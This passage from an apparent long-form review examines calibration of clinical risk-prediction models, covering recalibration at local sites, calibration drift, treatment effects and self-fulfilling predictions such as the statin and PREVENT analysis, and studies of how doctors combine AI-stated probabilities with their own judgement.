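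Verma and colleagues prove that the model with the best worst-case performance is the one that would be ideal where outcomes are hardest to predict. In this example, that is the hospital where half the patients have the event. At any other hospital, the model's calibration error is at most the difference between the lowest achievable loss at the hardest hospital and the lowest achievable there. At the hospital with a 20% event rate, that is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, the square of the 30-point gap between the two hospitals' event rates. Sometimes the hardest case is a blend of several hospitals, and the model may then be miscalibrated at all of them.

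The worst-case guarantee also covers only users whose losses match the training loss. In the table, a user who trusts the score of 50% treats everyone and incurs a loss of up to 0.32, whereas treating nobody would keep the loss to at most 0.30. The developer prepared for the hospital that is hardest under squared error, but this user's loss is highest at another hospital. Joint training of this kind therefore doesn't let one institution build the model and others apply their own losses.

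Multicalibration avoids this conflict because it assumes a single population, in which the true rate given a patient's record is calibrated for every group that the record can identify. Here, the true rate for the same record differs between hospitals. The developer could add the hospital's name to the record, but that doesn't help a hospital that joins later. Verma and colleagues suggest training only on populations that are about equally hard to predict, or correcting the scores separately at each site.

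### Recalibrating on local records

The simplest local correction works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The hospital collects past scores and outcomes and fits two numbers, a and b, by logistic regression:

ln(v′/(1 − v′)) = a + b × ln(v/(1 − v))

where v is the original score and v′ the corrected one. The intercept a moves all the scores up or down. The slope b spreads them out if it is above 1 and draws them together if it is below 1. The prevalence formula is the special case with b = 1. For the clinic with 3% prevalence, a is −1.28.

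Changing only the intercept can correct much of the miscalibration. With a = −0.97 and b = 1, the inflated scores of 12%, 40% and 80% from earlier sections become 4.9%, 20.2% and 60.3%, almost exactly the true rates.

Heart-risk scores in China also need a slope correction. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 79,497 adults in one Chinese community for ten years. Men had 35% fewer heart attacks and strokes than the pooled cohort equations predicted, and 29% more than PREVENT predicted. The slope for the pooled cohort equations was about 0.65, which means that people's actual risks varied much less than their predicted risks. Shifting every score by the same amount would therefore have left errors at both ends of the range. China-PAR was developed in China, yet women had 48% fewer events than it predicted. Some of the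 overestimation may come from a difference in definitions, because the study counted only strokes caused by a blocked artery, while the pooled cohort equations cover all strokes. Recalibration on 60% of the participants brought predictions closer to observed risks in the other 40%.

The best model may still vary from place to place after recalibration. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia* adjusted the intercept and slope of four diabetes scores in three groups. The FINDRISK score then had the smallest average error among African migrants and among Swedes, but the largest in Soweto, where the DESIR score did best.

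Isotonic regression can correct errors that don't follow this formula. It sorts patients by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the event rate falls as the score rises. For example, if patients at 15% have the event more often than patients at 20%, both groups get their combined rate. The merging continues until the rate never falls as the score rises. This works for any distortion that keeps patients in the right order, but it needs more data, and merging groups loses some refinement.

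How fully a site can check and adjust a model's calibration usually depends on its number of events rather than its number of patients. When events are rare, a hospital that has recorded d of them has an event rate that is uncertain by about plus or minus 2/√d of its value from chance alone. That is 40% of the rate with 25 events, 20% with 100 and 10% with 400. Estimating an intercept requires only this overall rate. Estimating a slope requires events at both high and low scores, and estimating a curve requires them all along the scale. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for drawing a calibration curve. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At their average rate, one hospital would need almost a year to collect 100 cases and almost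 two years to collect 200. A small hospital should probably adjust only the intercept, or pool its records with similar hospitals.

Recalibration can also go wrong. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* reports that 7.8% of a group of 1,401 people developed diabetes. The published Framingham diabetes score predicted 2.0%, and the recalibrated version predicted 16.9%. Logistic regression on the group's own outcomes would have made the average predicted risk match the observed rate, so the researchers must have adjusted the score differently. A common method is to replace the average risk factors and event rate in the formula with local ones, which assumes that each risk factor has the same effect everywhere.

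*Against reflexive recalibration* objects to correcting scores without asking why they are wrong. Researchers found that the Framingham heart score overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and recalibrated it for each group without discussing the cause. A clinic should lower its patients' scores if they have fewer recorded heart attacks because they are healthier. But if they have fewer because they can't easily reach a hospital that would diagnose one, lowering the scores would deny treatment to people who need it. The outcome data look the same in both cases, so someone who knows the clinic has to judge which explanation is right.

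### Drift and closed models

A correction that is right this year may be wrong in three years' time, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Davis, Lasko and colleagues measured this in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2017). They built seven models from the records of American veterans' hospitals and tested them over the following nine years. The AUCs held steady, but the models came to overestimate risk, largely because kidney injury became less common. The regression models drifted more than the random forest and the neural network. (Acting on a model's scores can also cause drift, which the next section covers.)

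Hospitals that monitor only the AUC would miss this. Dutta and colleagues found no change in the sepsis model's discrimination over their study period, but didn't track its calibration week by week. A basic check is to add up the predicted probabilities each quarter and compare the total with the number of observed events. If a model predicts 100 events, chance alone could explain a difference of about 20, so 130 observed events would be a warning.

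Developers find out late that a ten-year risk score doesn't fit its patients, because checking it requires people with ten years of recorded outcomes. Li and colleagues therefore recalibrated their scores on people who had joined the study in 2006 and 2007. Their correction fits people in China in that decade, and today's patients may differ again.

A hospital that stores a model's raw scores can make most of these corrections even if the vendor keeps the formula secret. Fitting an intercept, a slope or an isotonic curve requires only the scores and the outcomes, and correcting by group also requires the group labels. For a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes, the hospital must first define the outcome, for example as sepsis within eight hours of the score. If the software shows staff only an alert and keeps no scores, the hospital can do no more than count how many alerts were right.

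Retraining the model requires the vendor's help. The first Epic model had fixed coefficients. With the second, Epic chooses the design and the inputs, and the hospital matches the inputs to its own records and trains the model on its own patients. Epic told the health-care journalist Vaidya that this local adjustment was meant to address the differences between sites that Patel and colleagues found. It also said that it already advises customers to validate models locally. A large academic system with its own data scientists can follow that advice more easily than a rural hospital with nine sepsis cases a month.

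## When treatment changes the outcome being predicted

The theorem's third premise is that acting on a score doesn't change the event it predicts. The premise holds for weather, because covering a crop doesn't stop the frost. It also holds for diagnosis, because a biopsy doesn't change whether a man has cancer. It usually fails when doctors treat patients to prevent an event. For example, doctors prescribe statins to prevent heart attacks and strokes, so a patient's risk of these events depends on whether the patient takes a statin.

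"The patient's risk" can then mean three different things. Among patients with the same recorded facts, it can be

- the risk without treatment, r₀: the share who would have the event if none of them got the treatment
- the risk with treatment, r₁: the share who would have it if all of them did
- the risk under current care: the share who have it when doctors treat some of them and not others, as they do now

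Consider a group of patients whose risk is r₀ without treatment and r₁ with it. If doctors treat a randomly chosen share q of them, the group's risk under current care is (1 − q) × r₀ + q × r₁. A model trained on routine records learns this mixture, because the records contain only outcomes under current care. A clinician deciding whether to treat needs to know r₀ and r₁ separately.

The risk under current care can differ greatly from the risk without treatment. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) estimated the ten-year risk of death for Dutch patients who start haemodialysis at age 50 as 43% with kidney transplants as available at the time, and 59% to 62% if nobody received one. They also cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. For five of the models, follow-up ended at transplant, which aims at the risk without transplants.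 For three, deaths after a transplant were counted, which gives the risk under current care. Another three excluded everyone who later had a transplant. Reports on the other five didn't state how transplants were handled, so a user can't tell which risk those five predict.

### High risk with little benefit

Suppose the event costs L and the treatment costs h, in side effects and money. Not treating costs r₀ × L on average, and treating costs h + r₁ × L. Treatment is worthwhile when

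r₀ − r₁ > h/L

The left side is the benefit of treatment, which a patient's risk alone doesn't reveal. In this hypothetical clinic, nobody has received the drug before, so a calibrated model gives exactly the risks without it:

| Group | Patients | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Events prevented by treating the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 500 | 40% | 38% | 10 |
| Moderate risk | 500 | 20% | 10% | 50 |

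A clinic with enough of the drug for 500 patients prevents 10 events if it treats those with the highest scores, and 50 if it treats the others. No calibration check would reveal the mistake, because both scores are exactly right. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in cancer care. Most models there predict outcomes under the care patients received. Such a model can correctly identify a patient with a poor outlook without showing that one treatment would help that patient more than another.

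If doctors chose carefully whom to treat, a model trained on their records can also rank risks wrongly. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, retell a well-known case in which pneumonia patients who also had asthma did better than the rest because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. A model that doesn't account for this policy predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital used that model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would lose the intensive care that had kept earlier ones alive.

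### When risk is a good enough guide

Doctors can reasonably treat by risk if a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion ρ. The benefit is then ρ × r₀, so the patients at highest risk gain most. The rule becomes "treat if r₀ is above h/(ρ × L)", the threshold that Djulbegovic and colleagues derived from the relative risk reduction.

Statins are the usual example. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, apply a 25% relative risk reduction, taken from trials, to everyone. This lowers an untreated risk of 12% by 3 percentage points and a risk of 4% by 1 point. A pocket version of the 2026 American guideline, Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), justifies the new thresholds partly by citing trials that found a net benefit at ten-year event rates of 3% or more.

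The proportion doesn't have to be exactly constant for risk to rank patients correctly, as long as benefit rises with risk and side effects don't rise faster. But this has to be checked for each treatment. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, note that doctors often treat by risk without evidence that high-risk patients benefit more.

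The reply also depends on having a score that estimates risk without treatment. This is the bigger difficulty for statins, because it isn't clear that the PREVENT equations estimate that risk.

### PREVENT and the patients who never took statins

Statin use is one of PREVENT's inputs. Entering "no statin" gives the risk for people who aren't taking one today. Many of them will start within ten years, so this isn't the same as the risk without statins.

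*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system. The patients were aged 40 to 75 in 2013, had no cardiovascular disease or diabetes, and hadn't taken a statin for at least two years. Over the next ten years, 49% filled at least one statin prescription. The table gives average predicted risks and the share of patients who had a heart attack or stroke, or died of coronary disease.

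| PREVENT score | Predicted | Observed, everyone | Observed, never took a statin | Observed, took a statin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | about 9% | 3.8% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| 10% or more | 12.0% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 9.3% |

(The article gives 8.2% where the table has "about 9%", but its confidence interval runs from 8.6% to 9.9%, and its event counts also imply about 9%.)

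PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed rate for all patients taken together, but among patients in the 7.5% to 10% band who never took a statin, it predicted that 8.6% would have an event and 13.5% did. The older pooled cohort equations were much closer for such patients, predicting 8.6% in the same band when 8.3% had an event. Lee and colleagues conclude that doctors who rely on PREVENT alone to decide who should start a statin may undertreat.

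The study's design exaggerates this gap through what epidemiologists call immortal time bias. The study counted patients as statin users if they filled one prescription at any time before an event, death or the end of the study. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to start a statin, so they usually counted as a non-user. Patients who started in the sixth year must have already gone at least five years without an event.

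A hypothetical drug with no effect shows how large the bias can be. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a ten-year risk of 8%, and eight of them have an event each year. At the end of the second year, three quarters of those who haven't had an event start the drug.

1. By then 16 patients have had an event, and all 16 count as never having taken the drug.
2. Of the other 984, 738 start it and 246 don't.
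3. The remaining 64 events fall on both groups in proportion, 48 on those who start and 16 on those who don't.
4. The rate is 48 out of 738, or 6.5%, among users, and 32 out of 262, or 12.2%, among those who never took it.

These rates resemble the 6.1% and 13.5% at Kaiser, where about three quarters of the patients in that band took a statin at some point. If the patients started the useless drug after five years instead, the rates would be 4.2% and 17.9%.

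The study's own figures allow a better estimate. All the events among users came after they had started a statin, so if statins cut risk by 25%, the users' rate without treatment would have been 8.1% rather than 6.1%. Combining this with the 13.5% rate among the 27% of patients who never took a statin gives 9.6% for the whole band. On this estimate, PREVENT is about one percentage point too low, not five. The gap may be smaller still, because only 11% of users had tablets for more than 80% of the follow-up, so statins may have cut their risk by less than 25%.

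Even the one point is uncertain. Lee and colleagues also give rates adjusted for deaths from other causes, 10.1% for patients who never took a statin and 4.8% for users. With those rates, the same calculation gives 7.4%, below PREVENT's prediction. The study also left out people who quit the health plan within ten years but kept those who died, which pushes up the rates in every group. Doctors also didn't prescribe statins at random, so users and non-users may have differed in ways the records don't show.

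The study shows that PREVENT's predictions are close to the risk under current care in a population where half the patients go on to take a statin. If statins work, the risk without them must be higher. But the study can't show how much higher, and it is weak evidence for going back to the old equations, because they closely matched the same inflated rates. The size of that difference matters more since the guideline lowered its thresholds, because a small correction can move a patient near a cut-off of 3% or 5% across it.

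### Self-fulfilling predictions

A model is built on outcomes under past care. Once doctors act on its scores, their decisions change the outcomes that later tests will use. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and then treats only patients with a good outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients it was helping.

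The table compares this case, using hypothetical numbers, with a heart clinic that starts giving an effective drug to high-risk patients. Each has two groups of 100 patients. In the group whose treatment doesn't change, 60% of the hospital's patients survive and 10% of the clinic's patients have the event, before and after the other group's treatment changes.

| | Cancer hospital | Heart clinic |
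|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | treat everyone | treat nobody |
| Group whose treatment changes | fast-growing tumours | high risk |
| Model's prediction for that group | 40% survive | 40% have the event |
| Outcome once doctors use the model | 20% survive | 20% have the event |
| AUC before and after | 0.60, then 0.71 | 0.70, then 0.60 |
| Effect on patients | 20 more deaths | 20 fewer events |

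Use of the hospital's model has widened the gap in outcomes between the two groups, so the model discriminates better than before. At the clinic, the drug has narrowed that gap, and the model discriminates worse as a result. A manager who looked only at the AUC would keep the hospital's model, which is harmful, and withdraw the clinic's, which is useful.

A calibration check would flag both models, since each is now wrong by 20 percentage points for one group. The usual response is to recalibrate. At the hospital, this would lower the predicted survival for patients with fast-growing tumours to 20%, making it look even more sensible to withhold radiotherapy from them. Whoever does the check therefore has to ask whether the outcomes changed because the treatment changed.

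Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. The model uses one yes/no fact about each patient, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same. In that setting, if the treatment harms neither group and doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook, the AUC can't fall. The proofs don't cover hospitals that treated some patients and not others before the model arrived, as real hospitals usually did.

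They also prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment hasn't changed or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. If the model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the event rate at each score is the same both times. Because the model uses one yes/no fact, each score belongs to one group, so no group's event rate has changed.

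Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a model useless for treatment decisions, which slightly overstates the case. If radiotherapy did not affect survival in one group, stopping it would leave the model calibrated and spare those patients the side effects. In a model with many inputs, different types of patients can also share a score. Some may then do better and others worse while their average outcome stays the same, so calibration before and after deployment doesn't prove that no patient's outcome changed.

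Doctors do withhold treatment in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. If a hospital denies ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, such as some stem-cell transplant recipients, their survival may get worse. If the machines later improve, the hospital won't learn whether they help these patients, because it no longer tries them.

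*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that this loss of learning is a problem even when the patient would have died anyway. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome. Those patients are informative but not typical, since the doctor may have seen a reason for hope that the model's inputs didn't include.

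### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A developer can instead try to predict r₀, the risk if the patient never starts the treatment. Xu and colleagues did so with the records of 1.68 million British patients. Their model reduces a patient's risk by 25% from the day the patient starts a statin, then predicts risk as if nobody ever starts one. The average predicted ten-year risk at age 65 rose from 17.3% to 18.5% for men and from 9.9% to 10.4% for women. The share of men above the British treatment threshold of 10% rose only from 55.6% to 57.1%. The correction would probably be larger at Kaiser, where about half of the patients started a statin, compared with about one in seven in the British records. The method assumes that the 25% reduction, a trial result, holds for every patient, including those who stop taking their tablets.

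The developer can also estimate r₀ from the records alone by giving extra weight to patients who stayed untreated. If three out of four patients with certain test results start treatment, the one who doesn't counts as four. Van Geloven and colleagues list what this requires:

- The records contain everything that affected both the doctors' choices and the outcome.
- Every type of patient includes some who stayed untreated.
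- A patient's untreated risk would be the same in a world without the treatment.

No test on the data can confirm the first of these. The estimates of 59% to 62% for dialysis patients came from four analyses, two of them weighted. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because a fact missing from the records would be missing from all four. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, applied a related weighting method to statins. They found that models that ignored later statin use underestimated the risk without statins.

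Some shortcuts for handling treatment don't work. Leaving out patients who later start treatment, as the Kaiser comparison did, selects people by what happens after the prediction is made. Taking 25% off a PREVENT score to get the risk with a statin counts part of the drug's effect twice, because the data behind the score already include people who went on to take one. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart risk in New Zealand, warns that combining a risk model with treatment effects from elsewhere assumes that the model gives the untreated risk. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia add that some doctors enter a lower weight into a heart-risk calculator to see what dieting would do. But the calculator compares heavier people with lighter ones, so it doesn't show how losing weight would change a person's risk.

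Checking the calibration of these predictions is harder than making them, because nobody observes what would have happened to treated patients without the treatment. Xu and colleagues adjusted the follow-up times of statin users to what they would have been without the drug, and *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) does something similar. Sperrin and colleagues point out in the 2021 commentary that Xu's model and test assume the same drug effect. If statins really cut risk by 15% in these patients, the predictions would be too high and the test would not show it. A developer could test the model where few people take the drug, but such a population may differ in other ways.

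### Calibrating the treatment effect

Where benefit doesn't follow risk, the developer has to predict the benefit itself. Sadatsafavi and colleagues define calibration for such a model in the same way as for risk. Among patients with a predicted benefit of z, the average benefit should be z. No patient has both outcomes, but in a randomised trial the treated and untreated patients are alike on average, so the condition becomes

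(event rate among untreated patients with prediction z) − (event rate among treated patients with prediction z) = z

Suppose 400 patients in a trial have a predicted benefit of 5 percentage points. If 40 of the 200 untreated patients and 30 of the 200 treated patients have the event, the rates are 20% and 15%, and the difference matches the prediction. But chance could move that difference by about 7 points either way. Narrowing that margin to 1 point either way would take about 11,000 patients in each arm, all with the same predicted benefit.

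Sadatsafavi and colleagues order patients by predicted benefit, rather than sorting them into such groups, and keep a running total of the prediction errors. The total behaves like a random walk around zero if the model is calibrated and tends to drift away from zero if it isn't. This gives a formal test, but it still requires large trials, because a small one can easily miss errors that matter.

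Predicted benefits, like predicted risks, can be calibrated without helping anyone choose whom to treat, as happens when a model predicts the average benefit for everyone. Calibrated benefits also don't guarantee calibrated risks. If a model overestimates both r₀ and r₁ by 10 percentage points, the difference between them is still right. That is enough for a clinic that only needs to compare the benefit with h/L, but not for one that wants to estimate how many events to expect.

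The theorem holds again if the developer can supply the risk both with and without treatment. Suppose that among patients with the same pair of scores, a share r₀ would have the event without treatment and a share r₁ with it. A clinic can then use r₀ to calculate the expected loss from not treating and r₁ to calculate the expected loss from treating. Choosing the action with the lower expected loss does at least as well on average as any other rule based on the two scores. Each clinic can still use its own losses, but the developer needs trial data or strong assumptions to estimate both risks.

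### Randomised trials of the model in use

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. Researchers randomly choose which doctors get the model, then compare outcomes between all patients of the doctors who have it and all patients of those who don't. This design doesn't require assumptions about why past patients got their treatment. It is also more reliable than comparing outcomes before and after a hospital installs the model, because staff, drugs or other policies may have changed over the same period.

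Such a trial tests the model together with a threshold and how the participating doctors respond to the score. If the trial went well at clinic B, which treats above 30%, clinic A still wouldn't know whether to use the same model at 10%. A vendor can't run a trial for every clinic's threshold, so most clinics will still have to rely on estimates of r₀ and r₁.

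## How people act on a stated probability

The theorem's fourth premise is that the user knows nothing about a case except its score. This is rarely true of doctors, who have usually met the patient. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman argued in 2024 that the advice to trust calibrated predictions can border on tautology, because trusting them is bound to be best if people see only the prediction and we judge their decisions by the average result. But hospitals keep a doctor in charge because they expect the doctor to have information the model lacks, or to notice when the model no longer fits. If the doctor were meant to follow the score regardless, the hospital could automate the decision. Doctors may also have to show that a particular decision wasn't negligent, and a guarantee about averages is little help with that.

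The theorem also assumes that someone who reads "20%" acts as if the risk were 20%. Experiments show that people often don't.

### What an examination adds to a score

The three-group model scores 300 patients at 20%, and 60 of them have the event. A doctor checks each of the 300 for a sign that the model doesn't use, such as a lump. The model is perfectly calibrated in all three rows of this table.

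| What the sign tells the doctor | Patients with the sign | Of these, with the event | Risk with the sign | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something new | 84 | 36 | 43% | 11% |
| Only what the model already knows | 120 | 24 | 20% | 20% |
| That the score has an innocent cause | 108 | 12 | 11% | 25% |

In the first row, clinic B, whose threshold is 30%, should treat the patients with the sign. This adds 36 × 7 − 48 × 3 = 108 to the clinic's gain of 600 from the score alone. In the second row, the model already uses a blood test that gives the same information as the lump. In the third row, an infection has raised a blood marker that the model uses as evidence of cancer, and the doctor can see the infection.

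Calibration guarantees only that the average of the last two columns, weighted by the number of patients, is 20%. To decide whether to raise or lower the score, and by how much, the doctor needs to know how common the sign is among patients with that score, both with and without the event. Textbook figures for the sign aren't enough, because they describe patients in general, not patients with that score.

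A doctor who ignores this overlap counts the same evidence twice. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow on an X-ray raises the risk to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 4.75. A radiologist sees the shadow and estimates the risk at 20%, and an AI gives the same estimate from the same image. If both estimates rest on the same shadow, the risk is still 20%. A radiologist who treats them as two independent findings will multiply the odds by 4.75 twice and arrive at 54%.

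Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this error among 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Judged against the pooled opinion of five senior specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the AI's probabilities did not. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, which made them more accurate when its predictions were very confident and less accurate when they were uncertain.

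In the model of behaviour that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its probability as independent of their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues show that if underweighting were the only error, the AI would still improve diagnoses, so the harm comes from counting information shared by the two readings twice. When radiologists make these errors, it is best to assign most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. Training might change that, but for now the result counts against the usual plan, in which the developer supplies a probability and the expert combines it with everything else.

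### Scores that clash with the doctor's own judgement

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that a simple rule for using scores can fail even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. The rule is that the case for treatment is stronger when the score is higher and when the doctor is already more worried. The table uses round numbers to illustrate an example from the proof, with six groups of 100 patients. Each cell gives the true event rate.

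| Doctor's own confidence that the patient will have the event | Score 20% | Score 25% | Score 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 10% | 40% | no patients |
| High | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The scores are calibrated, since each column averages to its heading. The doctor's judgement is sound too, because the event rate rises from 10% to 25% to 30% as the doctor becomes more confident. But when the doctor's confidence is high, a score of 25% goes with a much lower risk than a score of 20%.

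With clinic B's threshold of 30%, the right policy is to treat the three groups at 40%, for a gain of 300 in the clinic's units. No rule that treats more readily as the two numbers rise can match this policy, because it can't treat the highly worrying patients at 20% without also treating those at 25%. The best such rule gains 100, the same as using the score alone. The doctor's knowledge could therefore triple the gain, but it adds nothing if the doctor uses it in this obvious way.

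Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use "rational" more narrowly than usual, to describe the obvious way of acting on a probability. A doctor who had this table could easily treat at 20% and not at 25%. But nobody has the table, and without it few people would guess that a higher probability calls for less treatment. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that the example is contrived, but one such reversal is enough for the theorem.

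### Aligning scores with the user's confidence

Their remedy is a property called human-alignment. Write h for the doctor's own confidence before seeing the score, and b for the score. The two are perfectly aligned if

P(Y = 1 | h, b) ≤ P(Y = 1 | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The condition is that if one group of patients has both a higher score and a more worried doctor than another, its event rate is at least as high. When this holds, some rule of the obvious kind is the best possible. If the event rates break the condition by at most α, with exceptions for a small share of patients, the best such rule loses at most α × (benefit + 1.5 × harm) per patient.

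A developer can achieve alignment by multicalibrating the score, with the doctor's levels of confidence as the groups. Doctors record how confident they are before they see the score, and the software corrects the score for that level of confidence. In the example, highly worried doctors would see 40%, 10% and 40% instead of 20%, 25% and 40%, and could apply their threshold to the corrected number.

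The developer still doesn't need to know the clinic's costs, but it does need a record of the judgements made by the clinic's own doctors, because doctors elsewhere may mean something different by "fairly worried". The judgements can also shift. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the confidence an AI displays. This made overconfident people better calibrated when the AI was less confident than they were, and worse calibrated when it was more confident. If such shifts last, a correction based on last year's judgements will go out of date.

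The evidence that alignment helps is encouraging but limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked at existing data on 471 Americans doing four tasks with an AI's advice, such as spotting sarcasm or guessing someone's income. Alignment nearly held in one task, naming the city in a photograph, which was also the only task where people with the AI did better than the AI alone. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so this result can't show that alignment was the cause.

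*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three of the four groups. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among people whose first guess was wrong, the share who ended with the best guess was at least 15 percentage points higher in the better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group.

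But biasing the cards also changed what the participants knew. The fourth group offers a cleaner comparison, because it saw the same kind of biased cards as the worst-aligned group and differed only in the AI's probabilities, which had been multicalibrated. Multicalibration raised the rate of best guesses by about 2 points. It had reduced the largest violation of alignment only from 20 points to 12, so a more thorough correction might do better.

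Alignment should also make a good policy easier to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment the best rule is one cut-off on the score for each level of the user's own confidence. With three confidence levels and a hundred possible scores, the user has to learn three cut-offs instead of what to do for each of 300 combinations. On data from two earlier experiments, a simulated learner that assumed perfect alignment could do better than one that didn't, even where alignment held only loosely. However, the learner needs to know the outcome of every case, including those it decided not to act on, and clinics often don't have that information.

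### Three meanings of trust

Developers often say that calibration makes a model trustworthy, and researchers test this claim with three measures that can give different results. Stated trust is whether people say they trust the model. Reliance is how often they follow it. Appropriate reliance, the only one of the three that improves decisions, is following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

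Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured all three in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 126 people to name the city in a photograph, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The three groups differed only in the confidence stated with the AI's advice.

| AI's average stated confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy after advice |
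|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI led people to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident AI led them to reject more correct advice. Yet stated trust hardly differed between the groups, and only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and gave them feedback on each practice task. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault. But they responded by trusting the AI's answers less, although these were as accurate as before, and by rejecting correct advice more often. Their final accuracy was no better, so telling people about the miscalibration was a poor substitute for correcting it.

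Doctors seem more inclined to ignore an AI than to follow it blindly. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases. The advice thus corrected 139 answers and spoiled 82, a net gain of 57 when it could have corrected 1,384.

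Showing doctors how confident the AI is doesn't seem to change much. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnosis at 7.82 when the AI's confidence was high and 7.69 when it was low. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), which didn't focus on doctors, found that displaying the AI's confidence made people less likely to follow wrong advice but also more likely to reject correct advice, with no direct gain in performance. People whose self-confidence didn't match their accuracy misjudged when to rely on the AI, whether or not the AI's confidence was justified.

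In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images with suggestions from an AI that was 81% accurate. When the AI's confidence was below 90%, the clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. When its confidence was higher, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to overreliance. This last result deserves little weight because, in the same analysis, they report a fall of 8.7 points at low confidence as insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with a significant fall of 1.5. The clinicians also saw the versions of the display in a fixed order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

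Asking doctors to judge whether the AI is right may not help either. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes a trial with 20 doctors in Japan, half of whom had to make this judgment. They judged correctly 61.5% of the time, but their own diagnoses (41.5% correct) were no more accurate than those of the other half (46%). With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

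### Correcting for how people read probabilities

If people misread probabilities in a predictable way, a developer could adjust the numbers to compensate. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried this using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people act on a stated probability p as if it were

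w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

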